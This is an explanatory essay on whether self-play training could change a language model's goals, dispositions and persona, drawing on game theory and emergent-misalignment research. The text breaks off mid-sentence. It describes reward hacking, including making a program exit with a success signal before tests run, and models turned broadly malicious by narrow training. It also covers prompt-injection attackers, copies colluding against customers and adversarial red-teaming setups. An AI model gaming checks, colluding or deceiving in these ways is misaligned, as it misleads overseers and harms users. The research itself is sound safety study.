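# How self-play and AI-versus-AI training could change a model's goals and personality

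## What self-play is, and what it might change

Self-play is a way of training an AI system in which the system, or copies of it, supplies the tasks, the opponents or both. A chess program that improves by playing its earlier versions trains by self-play, and so does a language model that writes programming puzzles, tries to solve them and learns from the attempts that worked. The method appeals mainly because it needs little or no human-written data, but it also gives people less direct control over what the model practises. Such training might improve a model's skills and change nothing else, or it might also make the model more combative, or more inclined to pass a check than to do the work the check is meant to verify.

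A model's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each output for each input. The rule is stored in the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and training changes the probabilities by changing the weights. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example outputs from people or a stronger model and adjust the weights to give those outputs a high probability. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns from its own outputs instead of examples. A scoring procedure gives each output a number called the reward, and the update raises the probability of outputs that scored well. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described RL as trying something random and doing it again if it went better than expected (Hart, 2018, *Ilya Sutskever’s Talk Transcript at ScaledML 2018*).

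You can see what SFT will teach a model by reading the examples. With RL you can read only the scoring rule, and the model may earn reward through behaviour the designers never anticipated. Self-play makes the result even harder to predict, because the tasks or opponents also come from the model and keep changing as it learns.

### From Go to language models

In Hart's transcript, Sutskever dates self-play to the 1960s. He says its first really impressive result came in 1992, when Gerald Tesauro trained a network to play backgammon against itself and it found strategies that experts had missed.

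The standard modern example is AlphaGo Zero, which the AI company DeepMind announced in October 2017. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had started from thousands of human games of Go. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that the new version used none. It began with an untrained network and random play. The network and a search algorithm chose moves together. Training then adjusted the network to predict those moves and the eventual winner, and the improved network went back into the search to play a slightly stronger round of games. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Its character was never much of an issue, because it could only place stones on a board and its reward was for winning, which was exactly what its designers wanted.

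By then Sutskever was making a much larger claim for self-play. In a message to Elon Musk and others on 12 June 2017, included in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he headed one passage "Self play as a key path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities). He argued that an opponent as good as oneself always provides the right amount of difficulty, so there is always pressure to improve. He also argued that the training gets "something out of nothing", since a game with simple rules can have an immensely complicated best strategy. In the 2018 talk, he added a practical reason, which was that computing power is easier to get than data and self-play turns computing power into data. He admitted that nobody had yet taken an agent out of its self-play game and fine-tuned it for a useful task that other methods couldn't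 handle.

The early systems that followed only played games. *SPADE* (2026) traces the history from OpenAI Five (the video game Dota 2) and AlphaStar (StarCraft II) to the first attempts with language models, where rewards are sparse and the "environment" is open-ended language. By November 2025, Sutskever had become less enthusiastic about self-play. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he said it had interested him as a way to make models from computing power alone, but the older kind, with agents competing against each other, was "too narrow". He said it was good for negotiation, conflict, strategising and certain social skills. He thought it was now being used in related adversarial setups, such as debate between models, or a model whose job is to find mistakes in another's work.

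He meant this as a complaint about capability. But dealing with rivals and handling conflict are about as close to character as skills get, so a method that trains little else could change a model's disposition fairly directly even if it is a poor way to reach general intelligence. His criticism also applies only to competitive self-play. Patel had assumed in his question that no one had publicly proposed self-play for language models, but several such proposals were already public, and the best known of them had nothing to do with negotiation.

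### How a model sets its own problems

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on coding puzzles it wrote itself. They called the system the Absolute Zero Reasoner. "Zero" means that this training used no human-written problems or answers. The starting models, mostly versions of the openly available Qwen2.5, had already gone through ordinary training on human text.

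One model plays two roles, proposer and solver. As proposer, it receives a few of its earlier puzzles and a request for something different, then writes a short Python program and an input. Suppose the program adds up the even numbers in a list and the input is 3, 4, 10. A code executor (software that runs programs) then checks the program, which must finish without an error, return something, and give the same output on two separate runs. It may not use certain modules, including ones for random numbers and hashing. If the program passes, the executor's output, here 14, becomes the official answer.

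The same model then gets a different prompt and acts as solver. There are three kinds of puzzle:

- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and has to predict the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and has to find an input that fits. Any input that works will do, so a list containing only 14 would count.
- In induction, it sees some input-output pairs and a short description, and has to write a program that also handles pairs it has not seen.

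The executor checks the answer, the new puzzle is added to the store of examples, and the loop starts again. Zhao and colleagues started the loop with a single puzzle supplied by hand, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they report that the model did not need it.

The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The proposer's reward depends on how the solver does. The solver attempts the puzzle several times, and if *s* is the fraction of attempts that succeed, the proposer gets 1 − *s*, except that it gets 0 when *s* is exactly 0 or exactly 1. Zhao and colleagues used eight attempts, which gives these values:

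| Correct attempts out of 8 | Solver's average success | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

Another rule lowers the score to −0.5 for a wrong but well-formed answer and to −1 for a badly formed one. A proposal that fails validation counts as badly formed.

Zhao and colleagues describe the proposer's reward as highest for puzzles of moderate difficulty, but their formula favours puzzles that the solver usually gets wrong. The reward is largest when the solver fails seven of its eight attempts, and little more than half as large when it fails four. A puzzle that draws eight failures gets nothing, as very hard puzzles often will, so the best puzzle on average is somewhat easier than one the solver fails seven times in eight. If the solver's true chance of success is *p*, the proposer's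 expected reward over eight attempts is (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)⁸, which peaks when *p* is about 0.26, or roughly one success in four. More attempts would move the peak towards harder puzzles, and with 64 it would be near 6 per cent.

Both sets of rewards then update the same weights. The update compares each reward with the average for the same role and puzzle type, so that easy points in one role don't outweigh the rewards from the other. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) treats the two roles as having different objectives, shaping the curriculum and completing tasks. Because the roles share weights, a single network practises both setting traps for a reader and avoiding them. We would need to test whether the trap-setting appears outside the training loop, since we can't work that out from the reward formula.

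The arrangement is common enough for the question to matter. *CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the proposer's reward with one based on where a task moves the solver, but it describes 1 minus the success rate as a common choice, and its own coding experiments also use shared weights. On the evidence so far, though, training the proposer adds little. When Zhao and colleagues left the proposer untrained and just prompted the current model for puzzles, the average score on coding and mathematics tests was 45.4, against 46.8 for the full method. This is a single comparison on one 7-billion-parameter model, but if the result holds up, a developer who distrusts the proposer's incentives could stop training the proposer and lose little test performance.

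### What the different forms reward

Researchers use the term self-play for kinds of training that reward quite different things. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) defines it broadly enough to include an agent that learns from copies of itself or from counterparts that evolve alongside it. Knowing what the training rewards is probably more useful for guessing what a model might become than knowing the label.

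In propose-and-solve self-play, as in the Absolute Zero Reasoner, the model is rewarded for posing problems that are hard to answer and for answering correctly. Something outside the model, such as a Python interpreter, checks the answers. This keeps the solver honest in a limited sense, because it can't get a wrong number accepted by arguing for it. The need for an outside checker also explains why most of this work stays in code and mathematics, where *Hallucination Self-Play* notes that automatic checkers are reliable.

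In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and training reinforces whatever helps a player win, including moves that work only because they mislead. OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play*, from October 2017, gives a small, clear example. The researchers put simulated robots into simple contests such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. At first they also rewarded the robots for things like standing up and moving forward, but they phased these rewards out until only winning and losing counted. The robots learned to tackle, duck and fake, though no one had written a reward for faking. A feint with a simulated body is a long way from lying, but it came only from the pressure to win. The robots also tended to fit their play to one particular opponent and fail against new ones, so OpenAI gave each of them several opponents. *SPADE* describes training language models on Adversarial Taboo,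 a zero-sum word game in which one player tries to get the other to say a secret word.

Models can also compete as attackers and defenders, for safety purposes. In *GPT-Red* (2026), the attacker is a language model that earns reward by making another model fail in a valid way, for instance through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the other model has to process. The defenders earn reward by resisting the attack and finishing their original task. They have to finish the task because a defender that refused everything would resist every attack but be useless. "Self-play" only loosely describes this setup, since the attacker faces a collection of different defenders, though both sides start from language models and improve together. The two sides are very unlikely to develop the same habits, because the attacker gets better at causing bad behaviour while the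 defenders get better at resisting it. A developer therefore has to decide which of them, if either, to release.

In Self-Rewarding Language Models, a 2024 method that *SPADE* summarises, the model judges its own answers and then trains on the preferences those judgements produce. It has no opponent and no outside checker. If its judgement is biased at the start, for example towards long or flattering answers, nothing in the training loop corrects it.

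The boundaries are not sharp. In both *Self-Questioning Language Models* and *SPADE*, one model writes problems and solves them, but agreement among its own answers replaces an external check, so proposing and solving are mixed with a good deal of self-grading.

### Self-play with no human text

All the language models above were trained on an enormous amount of human writing before self-play. If one of them is sly or kind afterward, the cause may be the writing, the self-play, or some interaction of the two.

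In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) used no human-written text and started with two small networks with random weights. One network, the generator, writes programs in a minimal programming language. Running these programs produces sequences of bytes, and the other network, the learner, trains to predict each next byte.

Cowsik and colleagues reward the generator for sequences that would change the learner's weights strongly, and in the same direction the weights have moved since the halfway point of training so far. A sequence the learner has mastered would barely change the weights, and noise would change them in unrelated directions, so both earn little. Rewarding difficulty alone, as in the Absolute Zero Reasoner, would let the generator earn reward by mixing in random bytes, which teach the learner nothing. The learner got steadily better at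 predicting real text, images and speech as the researchers added computing power, although they never used that material to update its weights. They did use scores on web text and DNA to choose some of the training settings, so a little information about real data leaked into training, as they acknowledge.

A model like this inherits no character from people, because its training data contains no examples of honest people, liars or helpful assistants. Any goals that a large version developed would have to come from the training loop and whatever built-in leanings the network has, so it would be the cleanest possible test of what self-play does by itself. The existing models can't serve as that test because they have fewer than 25 million parameters, compared with 7 billion in the Absolute Zero Reasoner's main versions, and they only predict bytes or write tiny programs, which leaves very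 little conduct to observe. Cowsik and colleagues also point out that such models can't learn facts about the world without contact with it. The same researchers expect that practical uses might start from an already trained model, which would bring back the character inherited from human data.

### Goals, dispositions and personas

It is hard to say what would count as evidence that training changed what a model "wants". Defining the word in terms of observable behaviour helps, but it leaves open whether the model wants anything at all.

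A goal, in this sense, is an outcome that a model's behaviour tends to bring about across varied situations, including ones not seen in training. Identifying a goal requires situations in which the candidate goals would lead to different behaviour. In one experiment, OpenAI took a robot trained to sumo wrestle, removed its opponent and hit it with simulated wind. It stayed upright, while robots trained only to walk fell over at once. This shows that a skill carried over to a new setting, but not whether the wrestler was aiming to push opponents out of the ring or just to keep its feet near the middle, because both aims would produce the same behaviour without an opponent. Distinguishing them would require another test, such as placing a motionless opponent at the far edge of the ring and seeing whether the wrestler approaches it.

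A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way, such as honesty, caution or willingness to exploit others. To measure honesty, for example, researchers can give a model many chances to gain by misleading someone and count how often it takes them. Comparing checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from before and after self-play shows whether that rate has changed. Dispositions and goals can vary separately, so a model may pursue a good goal recklessly. A natural test for the proposer in a puzzle-writing loop is to request a clear exercise for beginners before and after self-play, and check whether the later one is more obscure.

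A persona is a character that a language model can play, with a voice, typical reactions and a way of describing itself. Models can play many personas, but post-training, the stage after a model has learned from raw text, makes one called the Assistant the default. Researchers can observe this default by giving the model no instructions about character and seeing how it behaves over many conversations and under some pressure. Self-play might weaken the default or shift its traits, or it might change only how well the model does mathematics. The effect depends largely on whether training mainly selects among characters that the model already learned from human text, which is disputed. The Absolute Zero Reasoner is a further complication because its main versions began from base models, which have had no such post-training and so have a less settled default to change.

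We can't tell from higher test scores whether self-play has changed a model's goals or personality. The version of the Absolute Zero Reasoner that began from a coding model raised its average on mathematics tests from 23.9 to 39.1, a striking gain for a system that had practised only on its own code puzzles. But a mathematics problem has one right answer and gives a model no reason to deceive, so an honest model and one that merely gets answers past a checker will both write that answer down. Zhao and colleagues flagged some alarming lines of reasoning in one model, but the rest of their results are about whether answers were right.

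Test scores may not reliably show even how competent a model is. Sutskever told Patel that models do well on hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one and later bring back the first. He offered two explanations. The first, which he called the more whimsical, was that RL makes models "a little too single-minded and narrowly focused", which would be a change of disposition. The second was that companies choose training tasks with the tests in mind, and what models learn from those tasks generalises poorly. We would expect high scores under either explanation, so the scores don't help us tell which is right.

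## What game theory predicts

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each player's outcome depends on what the others choose. Its firmest results are for two-player zero-sum games. In these games, we can predict fairly precisely how self-play should make a model behave, at least on average, but we can say much less about what the model would want. When the players' interests partly overlap, the predicted behaviour depends on an easily missed detail of the training update.

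### Minimax and equilibrium

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and one player has to announce the probability of each of its moves before the other chooses. If it announces rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the opponent should always play paper, which earns 0.25 a round on average. The best announcement is one third for each move, because every reply then averages zero.

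Game theorists call this a minimax strategy, meaning one that makes the worst case as good as possible. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that announcing first does no harm in any finite two-player zero-sum game, provided the players may randomise. If *V*(*x*, *y*) is the first player's expected score when the players use strategies *x* and *y*, then

max over *x* of min over *y* of *V*(*x*, *y*) = min over *y* of max over *x* of *V*(*x*, *y*).

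Both sides equal the value of the game, which is zero in rock-paper-scissors. Strategies that achieve this value form an equilibrium, so neither player gains by changing only its own strategy. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) measures the distance from equilibrium by the duality gap. This is the total the two players could gain per round if each switched to its best reply to the other's current strategy.

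An equilibrium player is hard to beat, but it doesn't adapt to exploit an opponent's weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy averages zero against someone who always plays rock, while always playing paper wins every round, so RL would reinforce playing paper. A model in training therefore learns to exploit its current opponent, and it can approach equilibrium only because the opponent is learning too.

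### Why self-play can go in circles

The simplest kind of self-play trains each new version to beat the previous one. If the first version plays rock, the second learns paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. Each version beats its predecessor, but the fourth is no better than the first. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) traces this failure to an implicit assumption that a version that beats the latest one will also beat all the earlier ones. The assumption often fails in games with simultaneous moves or hidden information, such as poker and StarCraft, because strategies in these games can beat each other in cycles.

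In George Brown's fictitious play, from 1951, each player responds to all of the opponent's past moves instead of only the latest one. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, gives the pattern when both players start with rock and break ties in a fixed order. They play rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times and so on. After 900 rounds, each player has chosen rock 280 times, paper 300 times and scissors 320 times. An opponent who knew only those totals could gain about 0.02 a round. But each player has also just played scissors 59 times in a row, and an opponent who noticed the run early would have won nearly all of those rounds.

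Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these averages reach equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the duality gap always shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*t* after *t* rounds. Wang refuted this with a ten-move game. Abernethy and colleagues then constructed, for every whole number *k* of 2 or more, a game in which the gap shrinks only as fast as *t* to the power −1/*k*. When *k* = 4, the game has 20 moves and halving the gap takes about 16 times as many rounds. When *k* = 8, it has 76 moves and halving the gap takes about 256 times as many. These games are contrived, but they show that the averages are not guaranteed to settle quickly.

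Neural networks learn by small adjustments, which smooth out the jumps between moves but don't stop the circling. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies rules that gradually shift probability towards the moves that would have scored best so far. It proves that when learning is continuous and the game's equilibrium uses every move, almost every path of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, even though the average converges. Fixed-size steps tend to push strategies towards playing one move at a time, but the averages can still converge. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) proves that they do in a family of games that generalises rock-paper-scissors, assuming that both players start alike and learn by the same rule, as copies in self-play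 do.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that self-play provably converges to equilibrium in zero-sum games where nothing is hidden, such as Go and chess. When players have hidden information or partly shared interests, self-play can oscillate and produce a policy that opponents easily exploit. Most games a language model might play, such as negotiation, have one or both of these features, so AlphaGo Zero's success at Go is a poor guide to how stable self-play would be for language models.

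This circling affects character because developers normally release one checkpoint, not an average of them all. Suppose that in some bargaining game a pushy style beats an accommodating one, an evasive style beats the pushy one, and the accommodating style beats the evasive one. The released model's style would then depend on when training stopped, and a personality test on one checkpoint might be a poor predictor of the next one's personality. Developers can reduce the circling by training against a pool of earlier versions, for much the same reason that OpenAI gave its wrestling robots several opponents.

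### Many goals can produce the same play

If training does reach equilibrium, a player that badly wants to win at rock-paper-scissors will choose each move a third of the time. A player that doesn't care about the result and picks at random will do the same, so we couldn't tell the two apart even by watching a million rounds.

A player's feelings towards its opponent are equally hard to detect in a zero-sum game. Suppose a player values its own score plus *w* times the opponent's score, where *w* is negative for a spiteful player, zero for a selfish one and positive for a kind one. In a zero-sum game the opponent's score is minus the player's own, so the sum equals (1 − *w*) times the player's own score. For any *w* below 1, the player maximises the sum by maximising its own score. A player that hates its opponent therefore has the same best moves as one that cares about the opponent 80 per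 cent as much as it cares about itself. Nobody could distinguish the two by their win records at Go, though they would behave very differently in a game where both sides could gain.

Researchers meet the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) identifies which changes to a reward leave the optimal policies unchanged. Adding a second player creates further ambiguity. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates this with the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it. Seeing both hunt the stag is consistent with a huge range of reward functions, including some that would greatly change the game's equilibria. For this reason, *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set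 Estimation in Games* (2026) studies how to estimate the entire set of payoffs that fit the observed play, without picking one.

Play can reveal more about players' goals if the players are a little random. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) considers zero-sum games in which players choose better moves more often but still have some chance of choosing any other move. The frequencies then indicate how much better one move is than another, and under certain conditions an observer can recover the reward. Language models also choose by probability, so the result may apply to them better than a theory in which players always choose the best reply. The observer must still assume how the player turns payoffs into choices, and can recover only the payoffs of the game under observation. If winning always coincides with pleasing the judge, nobody can tell from play which of the two the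 model is pursuing. If the two later diverge, the model can pursue the wrong one, which is goal misgeneralisation. The safety theorem for Self-RedTeam, an attacker-and-defender method, has a similar limit, because it covers the defender's responses at equilibrium but not its motives.

### A prisoner's dilemma between copies

In a zero-sum game between copies, nothing the model does can raise their combined score. In games with mixed interests the combined score can change, and there may be several equilibria, some much better than others for everyone. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, define cooperation as the process by which a group steers itself towards the good equilibria. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma is a harsher case, since its only equilibrium is bad for both players. These are the payoffs to the player choosing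 the row:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Let one policy play both sides, cooperating with probability *p*. The two copies choose separately, and neither sees the other's move first.

Suppose the update credits each copy only for the effect of its own action on its own payoff. Against a partner that cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns 3*p* on average. Defecting earns 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 1. The advantage of cooperating is therefore

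3*p* − (4*p* + 1) = −(1 + *p*),

which is negative for every possible *p*. Each update makes cooperation less likely in both copies, and training moves towards mutual defection, where each copy earns 1.

Now suppose the update also counts the effect on the other copy. The quantity it increases is the expected payoff per copy when both use the same *p*:

3*p*² + 5*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = −*p*² + 3*p* + 1.

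Its slope is 3 − 2*p*, which is positive up to *p* = 1, so training now moves towards full cooperation, where each copy earns 3.

The entire difference is the benefit that one copy's cooperation brings to the other, which is 4 − *p*. At *p* = 0.5, a copy that cooperates loses 1.5 points and its partner gains 3.5. Even with the same game, network and starting weights, the model learns to cooperate if the update includes the partner's 3.5 points and to defect if it doesn't.

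This can be a very small change in code. A standard policy-gradient update, a common form of RL, weights each sampled action by a score. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) describes the version for independent learners, in which the score is the reward the agent itself later collects. Replacing that reward with the sum of both copies' rewards gives joint credit.

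Developers already train language models with both separate and joint credit. In *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), one model plays both sides of social games, and the update credits each side with its own return, measured against an average for that role. The Absolute Zero Reasoner also scores its proposer and solver separately. In *CoSTA* (2026), which trains a model to answer complicated questions about events over time, one policy acts as both coordinator and worker, and the reward for the final answer counts towards the decisions of both. These roles don't conflict, so joint credit is a sensible way to train them as a team, but its use here isn't evidence that it makes a model kinder in general.

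Philosophers will recognise the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. *Embedded Agency* (2019) observes that, depending on where you draw the boundary around "yourself", you might think you control both copies' actions or only your own. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) contrasts an agent that considers only what its own action causes with one that treats its decision as evidence about its twin's, which can lead it to cooperate. The two credit rules resemble these two ways of reasoning, but they operate during training. A model trained with own-action credit could still be capable of the evidential argument when someone puts the dilemma to it in words. Existing language models respond very differently to hints that the other player resembles them, according to *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*

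The prediction also changes if the copies meet repeatedly and remember what happened. Defecting now can then reduce a player's later rewards, so own-action credit need not lead to defection. Trivedi and colleagues cite a proof that simple learning agents in self-play can learn to collude in repeated dilemmas, which they count as a bad outcome. Two pricing programs that cooperate with each other, for example, do so at their customers' expense. A model could likewise be disposed to cooperate with copies of itself without having goodwill towards people.

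### How preferences evolve

So far the training has acted directly on behaviour. Economists also have a theory of how the preferences behind behaviour evolve, called the indirect evolutionary approach. Individuals act on whatever they want, but their numbers grow or shrink according to their material payoffs. Someone may want fairness or revenge, for example, while only the food they get affects whether their type spreads. The difference between preferences and payoffs is close to the difference between a model's goals and its reward.

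Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed in 2007 that the outcome depends heavily on whether players can observe each other's preferences. They assumed that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. If preferences are hidden, only equilibria of the material game can last, so players in the prisoner's dilemma defect. If preferences are visible, a population of defectors can be invaded by a few newcomers who want to cooperate with their own kind and defect against everyone else. The newcomers earn 1 against the defectors, as everyone does, and 3 against each other, so they spread.

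When preferences are visible, then, a stable outcome has to be efficient. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) restates their definition, under which a strategy is efficient if no other would give a higher payoff when both players use it. In the game above, the efficient strategy maximises −*p*² + 3*p* + 1, so it is full cooperation, the same result as under joint credit.

Later work suggests that preferences needn't be perfectly visible. In *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018), newcomers can upset mutual defection as long as preferences are not completely hidden. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* adds individuals who can deceive others about what they want. It finds that the highest types in a stable population must still play efficiently when they meet each other, but this does not protect the people they deceive.

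Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull asked what happens if preferences are hidden but like tends to meet like. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, found that evolution then favours a mixture of selfishness and morality. Writing π(*x*, *y*) for the material payoff from playing *x* against *y*, the stable type maximises

(1 − κ) π(*x*, *y*) + κ π(*x*, *x*).

The first part is the player's own payoff. The second is the payoff it would get if everyone acted as it does, which the two economists liken to Kant's categorical imperative. The weight on the second part, κ, is called the degree of morality. It equals the degree to which individuals meet their own type, which ranges from 0 when meetings are purely random to 1 when each type meets only itself.

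This is because a rare newcomer who plays *x* among residents who play *y* meets its own type with probability κ, so its average payoff is the expression above. If the residents maximise that expression, no newcomer can do better by acting differently. With our payoffs, the formula in the working version (Alger and Weibull, 2012) gives no cooperation up to κ = 1/4 and full cooperation from κ = 2/3. In between, the probability of cooperating is (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ), which is 2/3 when κ = 1/2.

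Even this theory doesn't determine what the survivors want. Alger and Weibull point out that if enough different types are possible, none is fully stable, because some other type will always respond with the same strategy and earn the same payoff. Evolution can remove preferences that lead to behaviour with lower payoffs, but it can't separate two preferences that lead to the same behaviour, which is the same problem we met with equilibrium play.

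### Which assumptions hold for gradient training

The link between evolution and gradient learning is partly exact. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that the standard equation for evolving populations, the replicator dynamics, is a special case of the learning rules they studied. In the prisoner's dilemma, the theory of moral preferences also connects directly to credit assignment. If the update credits each action with the copy's own payoff plus κ times the other copy's, the advantage of cooperating is −(1 + *p*) + κ(4 − *p*). This is zero at *p* = (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ), the same probability Alger and Weibull's formula gives. Own-action credit corresponds to κ = 0 and joint credit to κ = 1.

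Meeting one's own type helps a cooperative newcomer only because its partner has changed in the same way. Own-action credit leaves out this benefit because it estimates what would happen if one copy changed and the other stayed the same, even though the update will then change both. The theory's predictions for strangers therefore apply to copies in self-play, and they don't include full cooperation every time, even though copies always meet their own type.

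The evolutionary results apply more directly when developers train a population of separate models and keep the ones that score best. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018) did something similar by evolving an extra internal reward for RL agents. Standard theory predicts that altruism won't evolve when agents are matched purely at random, so one of the paper's methods matched cooperative agents with each other. This matching requires honest signals of cooperativeness, which agents in such games cannot normally observe.

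Even with identical weights, each copy of a model usually sees only the other's moves or messages, so the natural starting point is the case where preferences are hidden. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) tested transparency with small simulated learners that could predict each other's responses and anticipate each other's updates. Together, these two abilities reliably produced cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Ordinary self-play gives a model neither ability unless the developer builds it in.

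Evolutionary models assume that a newcomer with almost any preferences can appear, whereas gradient training takes small steps from wherever the model starts. For a policy with two actions, the expected push on the weights is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*) times the advantage, where *p* is the probability of one of the actions. Under own-action credit, a model that cooperates 99 per cent of the time therefore gets a push towards defection about 19 times weaker than one that cooperates 50 per cent of the time. Many language-model methods, including CoSTA, also penalise movement away from the starting model. A short training run could leave a cooperative model mostly unchanged, although *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that standard RL did make such models opportunistic.

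The theory also assumes that each individual has settled preferences and acts on them consistently. A language model may not, and training it on one game adjusts the same weights it uses to answer medical questions and write code. A model that learns to defect might learn a rule for that game only, or a general readiness to take advantage of people. Both would earn the same reward during training, so which one it learns depends on how the network generalises.

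## How training shapes a model's character: the competing accounts

Researchers disagree about what determines whether a habit a model learns in one game spreads to the rest of its behaviour. Most of them had ordinary post-training in mind, so we have to infer what their accounts imply for self-play.

### Training as evidence about a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) starts with pretraining, when a language model learns to predict raw text. To continue a novel or a forum argument, the model has to represent what the people in it believe and want, so it learns to simulate many characters. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, propose that each training example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response to that request.

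The strictest version of this idea applies Bayes's rule to training examples, treating each as evidence about the Assistant's character. Suppose the odds start at 1,000 to 1 that the Assistant is conscientious rather than malicious, and that a malicious programmer would put a security flaw in half of all answers, while a conscientious one would do so by accident once in 1,000. The malicious programmer is then 500 times as likely to give a flawed answer. One such example cuts the odds to 2 to 1, and a second makes them 250 to 1 in favour of malice. But if the user had asked for flawed code to use in a security class, both programmers would supply it and the odds would hardly move.

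Marks and colleagues think this version is somewhat too strong for the evidence, and real training moves in much smaller steps. The ratio is still useful for working out what their account predicts. For a model that solves its own puzzles, it predicts very little change, because honest and dishonest characters both give the correct output of a Python program. The prediction is less clear for the proposer, because someone who writes puzzles that most readers get wrong could as easily be a crossword setter as a spiteful teacher.

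How much we can infer about someone's character from a bluff depends on the setting. Honest people bluff at poker, but they rarely mislead a customer who thinks the conversation is sincere. Training a model on the same winning bluff should therefore damage the Assistant's character more if nothing in the prompt shows that the bluff is part of a game.

### Narrow training, broad effects

The main support for this account is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

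Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, measured the effect in four model families. They asked eight open-ended questions 30 times each and had GPT-4o score the answers for alignment from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1's score fell from 93.3 to 41.9 after training on insecure code, but it was 93.6 after matching training on secure code. The drop in that model therefore came from the flaws in the code, not from fine-tuning itself.

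Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same result with bad advice in eight fields, including health and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. They also tested RL, which is more relevant to self-play. When a grader rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, the model became broadly misaligned, even though a score carries far less information than a written example. It sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was adopting a "bad boy persona". Wang and colleagues infer that misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

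When trained with RL, versions of o3-mini without safety training became much more misaligned than safety-trained ones. The equivalent SFT experiments with GPT-4o showed no such gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model may matter more when a model learns from its own outputs, as it always does in self-play. If so, a model with an established Assistant persona should keep its character through self-play better than the base models that the Absolute Zero Reasoner started from.

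Wang and colleagues looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, many of them recognisable concepts. They identified features that became more active after the bad training, then turned each one up or down. Turning up one of them, which they called the toxic persona feature, made the original model misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Marks and colleagues point out that the same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so the fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a character the model had already learned in pretraining.

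Training a model to write bad code can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. Owain Evans, whose team discovered the effect, suggested in an interview with Qureshi (2026) that it occurs because pretraining text rarely contains a character who sabotages Python code but is ethical about everything else. In his account, a generally malicious character is more familiar, so the model learns it more easily. Evans admitted that this isn't a full explanation, because neural networks can also learn very specific habits. Other researchers have found that a prompt's distance from the training data in the model's internal representations predicts harmful answers, which suggests a rival explanation.

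### When the model finds the bad behaviour itself

In those experiments, researchers chose the bad behaviour and deliberately supplied or rewarded it. A closer comparison for self-play is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in November 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes the Anthropic study's method. The Anthropic team told a model about some coding hacks, either in its prompt or through invented documents added to its training. One hack makes a program exit with a success signal before any test has run. The team then trained the model with RL on coding tasks where the hacks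 would work.

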